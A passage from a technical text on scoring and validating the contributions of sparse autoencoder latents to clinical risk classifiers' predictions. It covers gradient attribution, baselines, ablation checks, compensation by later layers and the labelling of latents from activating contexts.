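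A linear classifier also gives each latent the same sign in every note, because $\langle w, d_j\rangle$ does not depend on the note and the activations are not negative. In Mu and Chen's classifiers, the layers above the SAE and the weights that combine the chunks respond to the rest of the text, so a latent can raise the logit in one note and lower it in another.

### Which output to score

Within a single note, Mu and Chen's choice of the logit over the probability does not affect the order of the list. By the chain rule,

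$$\nabla_t\, p = p(1-p)\,\nabla_t s ,$$

so scoring the probability multiplies every latent's score in that note by the same number. At a risk of 8% the factor is about 0.074, and a score of +0.14 becomes about one percentage point. The choice matters once someone averages scores over patients. A note with a predicted risk of 50% would then count about 25 times as much as a note with a predicted risk of 1%.

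Some classifiers have a separate logit for each class, and their probability depends on the difference between the two:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = s_{\text{death}} - s_{\text{survival}} .$$

If a latent raises the death logit by 0.3 and the survival logit by 0.5, scoring the death logit alone gives +0.3, although the latent lowers the predicted risk of death. Scoring the death logit minus the survival logit gives −0.2, which has the correct sign. Mu and Chen use the logit of the positive class, which equals the full log-odds only if the classifier has a single output.

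The difference is even more useful for a general language model, which has a logit for every token in its vocabulary. In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) asked Google's Gemma-2 models yes-or-no questions about patients, such as whether a note showed a risk of cocaine abuse. They scored latents by their effect on the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". For a question about giving pain relief, they reversed the subtraction to find latents that led the model to refuse it, so a positive score there meant a push towards "No".

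### The baseline

A contribution is always relative to some alternative. The formula above compares the note with a version in which the latent has zero activation everywhere. With another reference value $z'_{t,j}$, the score becomes

$$A_j = \sum_t (z_{t,j} - z'_{t,j})\,\langle \nabla_t s, d_j\rangle .$$

If the reference is the latent's average over many patients, the score measures how this patient differs from a typical one. A latent that is equally active in every discharge note can have a large score when the reference is zero and a score near zero when the reference is the average. Such a latent may raise every patient's logit, but it cannot explain why this patient's risk is higher than another's.

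The average can also give a score to a concept that the note never mentions. Suppose a latent for walking unaided has an average activation of 0.002 per token, with an inner product of −0.05. In a 4,000-token note that does not mention walking, its score is

$$4{,}000 \times (0 - 0.002) \times (-0.05) = +0.4 .$$

The score would be 0 against a zero baseline, so the list would not show that the missing statement mattered. But the average baseline compares the patient with a note in which the walking latent is weakly active at every token, which is unlike any note the model processes. A zero baseline is easier to interpret for a single note because any latent can be zero at any token.

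A third option is to take the reference from a matched text. Marks and colleagues used pairs of texts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", that differ only in the property of interest. For inputs without a matched text, they set the latent to zero. Clinical notes rarely come in such pairs, because a patient who cannot walk differs from one who can in many other ways. For a few attributes, a researcher can create a pair by editing a note. Ahsan and Wallace inserted either "African-American" or "white" into otherwise identical notes to see whether the output changed, although they still used a zero baseline to score the latents.

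### Adding up the tokens

Adding the token contributions for each latent produces a short list, but positive and negative contributions within a note can cancel. A latent that contributes +1.0 in the history and −0.9 in the discharge plan has a total of +0.1 and will rank low, even though its contribution is large in both places. Keeping the positive and negative subtotals shows the cancellation. The separate token contributions also show which passages of the patient's note contributed to a score.

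Repeated text also adds to the total, so if a doctor copies "COPD exacerbation" into three sections, each copy contributes. In a classifier that averages the states, each token's influence shrinks as the note grows, so the total depends on the share of the note that activates the latent. Mu and Chen's chunks overlap, and each token in an overlap has two states. Removing the latent from the note means removing it from both states, so the sum has to include both.

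Exact removal raises a further question, which is whether to remove the latent from all tokens at once or from one token at a time. Mu and Chen define the exact effect by removal from all tokens together. Ahsan and Wallace define theirs as the sum of single-token removals:

$$E_j = \sum_t \big(m(x) - m(x \mid z_{t,j}=0)\big),$$

where $m$ is the output that they score. The gradient formula approximates both, but the exact values can differ. Suppose a note mentions palliative care twice and either mention is enough to raise the logit by 0.6. Removing one mention changes nothing, so the single-token effects add up to 0. Removing both lowers the logit by 0.6.

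### What it costs

When the baseline is zero, one forward pass and one backward pass give the scores of all latents in a note. Exact ablation needs another run of the upper layers for each latent, or about 62 million runs for a dictionary of 8,192 latents and the benchmark's 7,568 test notes. Mu and Chen scored the whole test set with the gradient formula in roughly six minutes on one graphics processor.

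Skipping the latents that are inactive in a note may save little computation. Each token activates only 64 latents, but different tokens activate different ones, and a note has thousands of tokens. When Mu and Chen added up activations over whole notes for one of their baselines, they had to make an exception for SAEs in which more than 95% of the totals were non-zero. Exact ablation is still practical for a short list, since checking the top 20 latents in one note takes only 20 extra runs.

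### Where the method came from

The formula descends from patching experiments, in which a researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies an internal value from one run into the other and records the change in the output. Marks and colleagues write this effect as

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}) - m(x),$$

where $a$ is the internal value. Patching every value separately is slow. Attribution patching, which they credit to work by Neel Nanda in 2022 and later papers by other groups, replaces the second run with a slope:

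$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = (a_{\text{patch}} - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a} .$$

According to *SAGE* (2024), this estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of values. With a zero baseline, the second forward pass is unnecessary because the reference value is already known.

The survey *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two later lines of work. The first, from 2023, scores the connections between parts of a network. In the second, Marks and colleagues applied the estimate to SAE latents to study how Pythia-70M, a small language model, chooses between singular and plural verbs. Fewer than 100 latents and residual terms accounted for most of the behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it.

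They also used the scores to change a classifier. In its training data, gender perfectly predicted profession, so the classifier could learn either one. A person examined the latents that contributed to its output and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. This raised its accuracy at predicting profession on balanced data from 61.9% to 88.5%. CAST also removes unwanted latents from a classifier, but it selects them by label, regardless of their estimated effect. Mu and Chen compute attributions only after training, to show what the finished model relies on.

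The sign convention has changed between papers. Marks and colleagues subtract the original output from the altered one, so a latent that raises the output gets a negative score, and the +0.14 in the example above would be −0.14. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, subtracts the altered value from the original, as do Mu and Chen. Anyone comparing published scores or reusing code should first check the sign on a latent whose effect is known.

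### Integrated gradients, Shapley values and exact ablation

The gradient formula measures the slope only at the note's actual state. If the classifier has already reached the limit of what one kind of evidence can add, the slope there is zero and so is the score. *SAGE* recommends integrated gradients for this problem. The method averages the slope along a path from the baseline to the actual state:

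$$\mathrm{IG}_j = \sum_t z_{t,j}\int_0^1 \big\langle \nabla_t s\big(h^{(\alpha)}\big),\, d_j\big\rangle\, d\alpha, \qquad h^{(\alpha)}_t = b + r_t + \alpha\sum_i z_{t,i}d_i .$$

At $\alpha = 0$ every latent is absent, and at $\alpha = 1$ the state is the original one. Software approximates the integral by averaging over a few points. Marks and colleagues use ten, as does *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024). All latents at a layer share one path, so the method takes about ten times as much compute as the simple formula, regardless of dictionary size. Apart from the averaging error, the scores add up to the difference between the logit with all the latents and the logit with none. However, a state with every concept at 30% strength may be unlike any that occurred during the model's training.

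A path that removes only latent $j$ would give exactly $\Delta_j$, but it would need several passes for each latent, while exact ablation needs only one.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Let $F$ be the set of active latents and $v(S)$ the logit when only the latents in the subset $S$ are present. Then

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

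The Shapley value of latent $j$ is the average amount it adds to the logit over every order in which the latents could appear. Twenty latents already have more than a million subsets, so researchers approximate the value. One approximation, Gradient SHAP, adds random noise to create many baselines and averages the gradients. Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, note that it assumes independent features and a linear explanation. Latents are often not independent, because those split from one concept tend to occur together.

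A hypothetical classifier shows how much the methods' attributions can differ. A palliative care latent supplies 2 units of evidence of terminal illness, and a metastatic disease latent supplies 0.5. The classifier adds the sum of these to the logit, capped at 1. A kidney failure latent separately adds 0.22 to the logit.

| Method | Palliative care | Metastatic disease | Kidney failure | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
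| Gradient formula | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Exact ablation | 0.50 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 1.22 |
| Shapley values | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 1.22 |

Removing all three latents lowers the logit by 1.22. The gradient formula ranks kidney failure first because the evidence of terminal illness is so far above the maximum that a small change in it has no effect. Ablation gives metastatic disease a score of zero because palliative care alone is enough to reach the maximum. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both divide the full 1.22 among the three latents, but they differ on whether metastatic disease ranks above kidney failure.

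Concepts that affect the logit only in combination cause the opposite error. If a classifier adds 1 to the logit when infection and frailty are both present and nothing when either is missing, ablation gives each concept a score of 1, for a total of 2, although their combined effect is 1. Shapley values give each 0.5. If the logit depends on the product of the two activations, the gradient formula gives the same scores as ablation, and integrated gradients give the same scores as Shapley values.

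All four methods give the same scores when the logit is linear in the latents. Otherwise, the choice of method depends on what the scores are meant to measure. Ablation measures how the prediction would change if the model lost one concept and kept the rest. Shapley values and integrated gradients divide the prediction among the concepts, but a concept's share need not match the effect of removing it.

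*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats first-order scores as a shortlist to check by patching or ablation. This catches latents that the formula overrates, but it misses the palliative care latent in the table, whose score of 0 would keep it off the shortlist. Adding the most active latents to the shortlist, whatever their scores, may catch such cases.

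### A comparison in clinical neuroscience

Mamalakis and colleagues compared attribution methods on ModernBERT, a transformer they trained to classify participants in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative. The input was text generated from structured records, including demographics, vital signs and memory tests. In the two-class task, the group labelled "Alzheimer" consisted of people with mild cognitive impairment. They applied six methods to the model's last layer, with and without an SAE, and traced importance back to 512 input positions. The results are therefore scores for parts of the text rather than ranked lists of named concepts.

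They used three measures. Sparseness is higher when a few positions hold most of the importance. The other two measure how much an explanation changes relative to a small change in the input or in the output, so lower values mean greater stability. For 200 people in the group labelled "Alzheimer", the results for sparseness and for changes relative to the input were:

| Method | Sparseness, no SAE | Sparseness, SAE | Change, no SAE | Change, SAE |
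|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation only | 0.32 | 0.30 | 14.3 | 21.3 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.33 | 0.20 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.30 | 0.12 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.32 | 0.08 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Layer conductance | 0.40 | 0.39 | 12.4 | 5.6 |
| Ablation | 0.52 | 0.52 | 23.2 | 23.6 |
| Learned consensus | 0.42 | 0.27 | 5.1 | 1.6 |

Layer conductance is related to integrated gradients. The last row is the researchers' own method, a network that learns to produce one explanation from the six. With an SAE, it was the most stable method by a wide margin, but this partly reflects its training objective, which includes the same stability and sparseness measures.

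For the three main gradient methods, the SAE left stability almost unchanged and made the explanations more diffuse. Mamalakis and colleagues describe highly significant "stability gains" for integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP, but they tested the falls in sparseness, which are losses because they define higher sparseness as better. However, in a three-class task, the SAE raised the sparseness of integrated gradients from 0.11 to 0.39 for people with late mild cognitive impairment.

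The comparison does not establish which method gives the correct order, because none of the three measures tests whether the scores match the effects of removal. An explanation that was identical for every patient would be perfectly stable but useless. Ablation was the least stable method in the table even though it records actual changes in the output. The model may respond differently to similar inputs, in which case a faithful explanation has to change too. Mamalakis and colleagues also gave the highlighted text to ChatGPT-5.1. It found more clinically meaningful patterns in the versions that used an SAE, which is evidence that those versions are more plausible.

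### What the sign means

A score of +0.14 means that the latent raised the logit for this note by an estimated 0.14 compared with its absence, and a negative score means that it lowered the logit by the same estimated amount. Mu and Chen rank latents by absolute score to find the most influential ones, but keep the sign when they present the evidence for a single prediction.

The sign of a latent's score can change from one token to another. In the worked example, the same latent raised the logit at one token and lowered it at the other. A latent for metastatic disease may be active both at "new liver metastases" and at "no evidence of metastases", and the layers above can combine it with "no" to reverse its effect. Labels that name a topic are especially easy to misread. Mu and Chen's "gait/mobility status" could in principle cover both a patient who walks unaided and one who is confined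 to bed. A negative score beside that label does not show which patient the note describes, so a reader has to look at the passage.

The sign also does not indicate a risk or benefit to the patient, because the calculation does not involve what would happen under different care.

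## Checking the scores against actual removal

A signed attribution estimates how far the logit would move if a latent's contribution were removed. Anyone with access to the model can test these estimates by sampling some notes, choosing a set of latents in each, and ablating them one at a time, restoring each latent before ablating the next. Each ablated latent then has an estimate $A_j$ and a measured change $\Delta_j$ in the logit.

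Spearman correlation compares the order of the estimated and actual effects, while Pearson correlation compares their values and gives most weight to the largest. Both can equal 1 even when every estimate is wrong. For example, they equal 1 if removal changes the logit by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the estimates are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, although each estimate is double the true effect. A check therefore also needs to measure the size of the errors.

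### The CAST check

Mu and Chen drew 30 notes at random from the test notes with a predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95. In each note they tested the 100 most active latents and the 100 with the largest scores, about 180 different latents in total. Only about 20 latents were in both groups, so strong activation was a poor guide to a large score in these notes.

The Spearman correlation averaged 0.976 across the notes, with a median of 0.978 and quartiles of 0.970 and 0.986. The Pearson correlation averaged 0.935. The mean relative error, which compares the size of the errors with that of the measured effects, was 0.38. Mu and Chen attribute this error to the curvature the estimate leaves out, and conclude that it has little effect on the order or the signs.

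The scores are therefore more reliable for ranking concepts than for measuring how much each one changes the prediction. For the woman with COPD, the score of −0.5 for independent ambulation implies that her predicted risk would be 12.5% without that contribution. If the true effect were 38% smaller or larger, the risk would be 10.6% or 14.8%.

A high Spearman correlation over 180 latents also says little about the few that a reader will see. The formula is

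$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j \delta_j^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $\delta_j$ is the difference between a latent's two ranks and $n$ is the number of latents. Suppose that half of the 180 latents raise the logit and half lower it. The estimate wrongly gives the three strongest risk-raising latents scores near zero, which puts them at ranks 88 to 90, and it places all the others in the right order. The squared differences add up to 23,490, and $\rho$ is still 0.976. Such a note would usually have a low Pearson correlation, so the mean of 0.935 suggests that errors this bad are uncommon. A count of how many of the true top ten appear in the estimated top ten would settle the matter, but Mu and Chen do not report one.

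Errors of this kind occur in other models. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared gradient estimates with exact patching for GPT-2's attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. One head ranked 7th of 144 by its exact effect but 27th by the estimate, which was 4.4 times too small. In a task that involves comparing two-digit numbers, the estimates identified only 70% of the true top five heads.

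The estimates were much better for SAE latents. For roughly 2,500 latents at each of two GPT-2 layers, the correlation between estimate and exact effect was above 0.999. However, Zhang and Wang replaced each latent's activation with its value from a prompt where the names were swapped, whereas the CAST check deletes a latent from every token of a long note.

The CAST check also left out every note with a predicted risk below 5% or above 95%. Very high predictions may rest on more signs of terminal illness than the classifier can use, and a slope is most likely to mislead in those cases. Patients with such predictions would also get the most prominent warnings. Mu and Chen do not state which encoder, layer or type of SAE they checked, so the result may not hold equally for all of their models.

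### Using a few exact measurements

Zhang and Wang trace most of the estimation error to how later layers respond to an edit. They correct for it by computing the curvature term $q_j$ from the Taylor expansion. When they set GPT-2's attention heads to zero, the correction reduced the median error from 13.2% to 2.2%. The correction takes one forward and two backward passes for each component, so running the exact removal is simpler for a short list of latents.

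Exact measurements can also improve the estimates for unmeasured components. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many estimation errors within one prompt have the same sign. Their method measures a sample of components exactly, takes the median error and shifts all the unmeasured estimates by that amount. It uses the remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements in layers of up to 14,336 neurons, this lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time to measure only the components with the largest estimates.

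Both strategies found nearly all of the ten largest effects, which supports checking the top of a list exactly. But the errors for the top components were a poor guide to errors elsewhere. When Zhang and colleagues applied the median error from those components alone to the rest, the average error rose in eight of nine settings. The sample therefore has to include components with small estimates too.

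### What single removals miss

Even a perfect match between estimates and single removals can leave out important facts about a prediction. Let $a$ and $b$ be the activations of two latents, both equal to 1, and consider two possible logits:

| | $s = \min(1, a+b)$ | $s = ab$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient score of each latent | 0 | 1 |
| Change when one latent is removed | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the two scores | 0 | 2 |
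| Change when both are removed | 1 | 1 |

In both cases the estimates equal the measured changes exactly, so a check like Mu and Chen's would show no error. Yet the scores add up to 0 in one case and 2 in the other, while removing both latents together changes the output by 1 in each case.

A diagnosis stated twice can behave like the capped sum. Suppose a note's history section mentions metastatic colon cancer, its discharge diagnoses include "liver mets", and the two wordings activate different latents. If either latent alone is enough to raise the logit as far as it will go, both get a score of zero. The cancer is then missing from the list, although the prediction depends on it. *AtP* (2024) examines this kind of saturation as one of the failure modes of gradient estimates.

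The product is like clinical findings that matter only in combination. For example, low blood pressure and a raised lactate level may each be harmless alone but can indicate shock together. A reader who adds their scores counts the combined effect twice.

Removing both latents together reveals either pattern. The interaction is

$$I_{ab} = \Delta_{ab} - \Delta_a - \Delta_b ,$$

where $\Delta_{ab}$ is the change when both are absent. It is +1 for the capped sum, −1 for the product and 0 when the effects simply add. Testing every pair among 180 latents would take 16,110 runs per note, but the top 20 have only 190 pairs. Pairs still miss a diagnosis stated three times, because removing any two of the mentions leaves the third.

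### Compensation by later layers

Trained networks show similar redundancy. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed single attention layers from language models and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and might have explained the effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the finding to individual attention heads in several models, where the compensation was incomplete and noisy.

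When a component is removed, backups can hide most of its contribution. For example, GPT-2 should complete "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads are largely responsible for supplying the name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that removing all three changed the model's preference for the correct name by only 0.28 logits, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the three heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

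Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-removal effect as a component that does nothing, so no score based on those measurements can tell the two apart. Their method measures the effect of removing each candidate with the main components present and again without them, then ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. It identified the eight backups with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score from the intact model. An auditor could do the same with a concept list by removing the palliative care latent and measuring the other latents again.

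A more recent explanation is that much of the apparent repair was there all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four language models that judged statements true or false. They varied the strength $\lambda$ of the main signal from its normal value of 1 to its reverse, −1, and measured what later units contributed to the answer. The contribution of a unit $r$ followed a nearly straight line:

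$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda .$$

Of the 81 later units that the main signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. In 52 of these the slope was negative, so the unit opposed the main signal in the intact model, and weakening the signal reduced that opposition. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes a similar effect in Pythia-410M, where suppression by other heads fell almost to zero and the backup response grew as researchers removed ten heads one after another.

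A good match between scores and removals cannot rule out compensation if it is often linear in this way. The gradient and the measured change both include the opposing units' response, so they correctly predict the output without the latent but understate the evidence the latent supplies.

These experiments used models that generate text, and mostly examined heads and neurons. In Mu and Chen's classifiers, only the layers above the SAE can compensate for a removal, and an SAE near the top has fewer layers above it that can do so than one at layer 8. The weights that combine the chunks could also shift towards other parts of the note.

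*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) used the same name-completion task to test SAE latents in GPT-2 that responded selectively to particular names. Removing one latent lowered the preference for the correct name by about 0.7 logits, but removing fifteen together left the model correct on 98% of prompts. Accuracy is a coarse measure here because the preference averaged 3.73 logits before any removal and could fall a long way before the answer changed. The fifteen latents also accounted for only 31% of the variance in the states, so the rest of the states could have carried the same information.

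### Editing only the latent

A removal test is informative only if the edit removes the concept and changes nothing else. One common method encodes the state, sets a latent to zero and passes the decoded copy to the next layer. This also deletes the residual $r_t$, the part of the state that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The state therefore changes by $-z_{t,j}d_j - r_t$, and the measured effect combines both losses. Mu and Chen avoid this by subtracting only $z_{t,j}d_j$ from the original state, so their relative error of 0.38 does not come from poor reconstruction.

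Sainsbury and colleagues compared the noise from two ways of editing states in FlatASCEND, their model of coded patient records. Replacing whole states with copies produced noise of about ±0.43 in the odds ratio. Applying only the intended change reduced it to ±0.005, an 86-fold reduction. The second method leaves the state exactly as it was when no latent is altered.

The next experiments tested latents that respond to a high INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots. The drug warfarin raises INR, so removing these latents should have weakened the link between warfarin and INR in the patient histories that the model generated. At layer 6, replacing the states changed the warfarin effect by +0.034, the wrong direction, while the cleaner edit changed it by −0.010. But removing random sets of equal size produced changes from about −0.01 to +0.04. In all four experiments, the effect of the chosen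 latents fell within the range for random sets. The cleaner edit removed the noise, but the random sets were still needed to show that the result was not specific to INR.

The edited state is still unnatural when the residual is kept, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out. Zero is an ordinary value for any one latent, but the combination of values is unusual. After the edit, the state at the word "metastatic" lacks its cancer latent, while related latents and the states of neighbouring words still carry information about the cancer. The upper layers may never have received such an input in training, and part of the change in the logit may be due to this unfamiliarity. Artifact latents in CAST are an exception, because the upper layers learned the task on states without them.

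An unnatural edit can change a model's output through a part of the network that is normally inactive. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from earlier research in which a patch changed a model's answer through a route the model had not used before the edit, so the change did not show how the model had reached its original answer.

Partial removal is somewhat safer because small edits keep the model's state closer to normal. In the capped example, scaling both latents to 75% and then 50% of their strength leaves the logit at 1, and scaling them to 25% lowers it to 0.5. This delayed fall shows that the latents are redundant. A sudden jump near complete removal would be a reason to suspect an unnatural state. Another option is to replace the latent's activation with values from real notes in which the finding is absent, although those notes may differ in other ways.

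### A checklist for validation

- Run the edit with no latent changed. The logit should stay the same, and any movement is an error in the procedure.
- Include confident predictions. Sample notes with risks below 5% and above 95%, and report their results separately from the rest.
- Report top-$k$ agreement, meaning the number of latents with the $k$ largest measured effects that also appear in the estimated top $k$, for the list length that readers will see. Count wrong signs too. The tested latents should include highly active ones and a random sample as well as those with high scores.
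- Remove groups. Useful ones are the whole top ten, all latents with related labels and the pairs among the top 20. Compare each joint change with the sum of the single changes, and measure the remaining latents again once the top ones are gone.
- Use random latents as controls. Match them to the chosen group in number and in the size of the vector that the edit subtracts, and draw enough random groups to show the range of changes that arbitrary edits produce.

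## Selecting text examples and labelling the concepts

A removal test measures how far a latent moved the logit, but not what the latent stands for. Readers rely on the concept label for that, which a person or a language model writes from text on which the latent is active. Clinicians will read "COPD exacerbation, +0.4" and never see the latent's index number, so a wrong label can make an accurate score misleading.

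### Finding the contexts

The usual procedure starts by running a large set of notes through the model and the SAE and recording each latent's activation at every token. For each latent, software then sorts the tokens by activation and extracts a window of text around each of the top tokens. These windows are the latent's maximally activating contexts. Mu and Chen use ten per latent.

Window length matters because a token's state can depend on distant text. In ClinicalBERT, a latent may be active at "COPD" only because the heading "Past Medical History" appears 200 tokens earlier, and a short window would leave out the heading. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used windows of 32 tokens and expected to miss latents that respond to longer passages. Wu and colleagues also retrieve neighbouring tokens on which the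 latent is active, since medical terms often span several tokens.

The choice of text determines which latents researchers can label. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through Gemma-2-9B and a set of SAEs with 131,000 latents each. On average, 15% of a layer's latents were never active, and 30% were active fewer than 200 times. With text closer to the SAEs' training data, those figures fell to 1% and 15%. Likewise, finding enough examples to label a clinical latent for a rare disease may take far more notes than for one representing high blood pressure.

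Clinical notes are also repetitive. MIMIC-IV has more than two discharge summaries per patient on average, and doctors copy text from one note to the next, so the ten strongest contexts may be ten copies of one sentence about one person. Templates cause similar repetition across patients. For three of the walking latents in the CAST study, Mu and Chen print the same standard line as the example, "activity status: ambulatory - independent".

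A simple filter keeps one context per patient and merges windows that are identical after dates, numbers and placeholders are removed. The researcher should record how many copies the filter removed. If 95 of a latent's top 100 contexts are the same template line, the latent may respond more to the template than to the patient's ability to walk.

Duplicates do further harm if the same text is used both to write a label and to test it. In a study of medical search, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, avoided this by excluding from the test any passage that came from the same article as a labelling example. For clinical notes, the equivalent is to hold out whole patients.

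### What the strongest contexts leave out

The ten contexts where a latent is most active are a tiny and unusual sample of its activations. In Mu and Chen's main SAEs, 64 of 8,192 latents are active at each token, so the average latent is active at one token in 128. Over the 410 million tokens of SAE training, the average latent is therefore active about 3.2 million times, and the top ten make up about one in 320,000 of those activations.

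The best-known warning about such samples comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021). BERT is a general language model with the same design as ClinicalBERT. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, chose a random set of neurons in its last layer, and read the ten sentences that most activated each one. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of particular songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with the dates of historical events, and those from novels described characters taking documents or business cards out of a briefcase or pocket. Anyone who had read only one of these three sets would have confidently given the neuron a label that didn't fit the other two.

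To measure how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues mixed top-ten sets with sets of random sentences. Two annotators judged each set without knowing which kind it was.

| Ten sentences shown | Number of sets | Both found a pattern | Only one found a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

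Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The random directions are an even bigger problem for labelling latents, because their top sentences looked as meaningful as those of real neurons, although nothing in BERT's training had singled them out. Ten top sentences that share a concept are therefore poor evidence that the model has a unit for that concept.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences that lie farthest along any direction tend to resemble each other and look like a concept. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the top cluster differs between collections. Unusual sentences contributed too. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences most distant from the rest accounted for 48% of all top activations, although the illusion persisted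 without them. Annotators may also have read some of the patterns into the sentences, since one recorded 1.6 patterns per set and another only 0.56.

Some of the structure was real. For about 28% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less common in the Quora questions as the neuron's activation rose. This was true in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, and a label should describe stable links of this kind.

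The BERT study used neurons and one vector per sentence, whereas a clinical SAE has latents trained to be sparse and active at single tokens. Later tests on SAEs found a milder version of the problem. Paulo and colleagues labelled more than 500 latents twice, once from the contexts that activated each latent most strongly and once from contexts across its whole activation range. They tested each label on 100 passages that did not activate the latent and 100 that did, with ten from each tenth of the range. Labels based on the strongest activations were better at ruling out non-activating passages, but they missed more of the activating ones, and their accuracy fell fastest where activation was weak.

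In one case, the contexts that activated a latent most strongly suggested the idea of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Contexts from the whole range of activations showed that the latent was also active on "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television character. The broader label classified 93% of passages correctly, compared with 74% for the narrower one.

Medical abbreviations could easily produce the same error. "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate. If a latent responds to the letters and its ten strongest contexts come from neurology notes, its label will be "multiple sclerosis". A heart patient's list of concepts could then include multiple sclerosis, which the patient does not have, with a correctly computed score. The signed attribution adds up all the latent's activations in the patient's note, and most of those will be far below the maximum.

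A latent's top ten tokens can be less alike in meaning than its top two. Wu and colleagues measured this similarity among each latent's strongest tokens in a medical coding model. For their more coherent SAE, it averaged 0.313 for the top two tokens and 0.275 for the top ten. A random dictionary scored 0.259 and 0.236, so the SAE's advantage was small.

### Sampling the whole range

The obvious remedy is to divide a latent's activations into bands and take examples from each. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which writes labels in a structured language instead of free text, tests its labels this way, using 50 activating examples spread evenly over ten bands.

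Wider sampling can also make a label worse. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent whose strongest contexts were about food, often leftovers. A label based on those contexts classified 89% of passages correctly. When the labelling model was given contexts from the whole range, it produced a vague description of words near prepositions and articles, which classified only 54% correctly. Weak activations are far more common than strong ones, so bands that each hold the same number of activations give most of the examples to weak activations. Labelling each band separately and comparing the labels can avoid this problem. If the top band is about food and the lower bands have no clear theme, a list can omit the food label unless the latent's activation in the patient's note is high enough to justify it.

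Silent examples, passages on which the latent is inactive, show what a concept excludes. Random ones are usually too easy to tell apart from active passages. Most of the latents that Paulo and colleagues studied are active on less than 0.1% of the text, so a random silent passage will rarely contain the relevant word, and almost any label on the right topic will exclude it. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) describes a latent in a small language model that was active on "search", "searching" and "quest", which made its label look obvious. But the same passages contained other instances of these words on which the latent was inactive. The researchers had missed this partly because their silent examples were random.

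Close negatives are silent examples that resemble the activating ones. For a latent provisionally labelled "COPD exacerbation", a researcher could run passages like these through the model:

| Passage | What activation here would suggest |
|---|---|
| "COPD, stable on home inhalers" | The latent responds to the disease, with or without a flare-up |
| "Asthma exacerbation" | It responds to flare-ups of other lung diseases |
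| "Worsening leg pain" | It responds to worsening of any kind |
| "No evidence of COPD exacerbation" | It responds to the topic even when the note rules it out |
| "Return if your breathing gets worse" | It responds to warnings in discharge instructions |

Real notes can supply such passages too. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking them from the contexts of latents with similar decoder directions.

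*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) reports a test with close negatives on the Qwen family of language models. For each chapter of the ICD-9 diagnosis codes, such as circulatory diseases, the researchers took the ten features that best identified discharge notes from that chapter. The selection guaranteed that all ten were active on full notes from the chapter. On average, only 0.3 to 0.6 of the ten were active on notes from the neighbouring chapter, such as respiratory diseases, and almost none were active on sentences about sport or food.

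A bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction" activated only 2.0 to 2.7 of the ten features. The researchers conclude that the features depend on the clinical narrative as well as the name of the disease. Length could also explain the result, because a full note has thousands of tokens that might activate a feature and a diagnosis has only a few. The comparison between chapters avoids this problem because it uses only full notes.

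### Relabelling general latents on clinical text

The BERT result implies that a label written from one kind of text may not suit another. Ahsan and Wallace encountered this problem when they applied SAEs trained on general text to hospital notes. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores descriptions of latents. When they read the passages in MIMIC-III discharge summaries that activated the most frequently active latents, several labels seemed wrong or too general.

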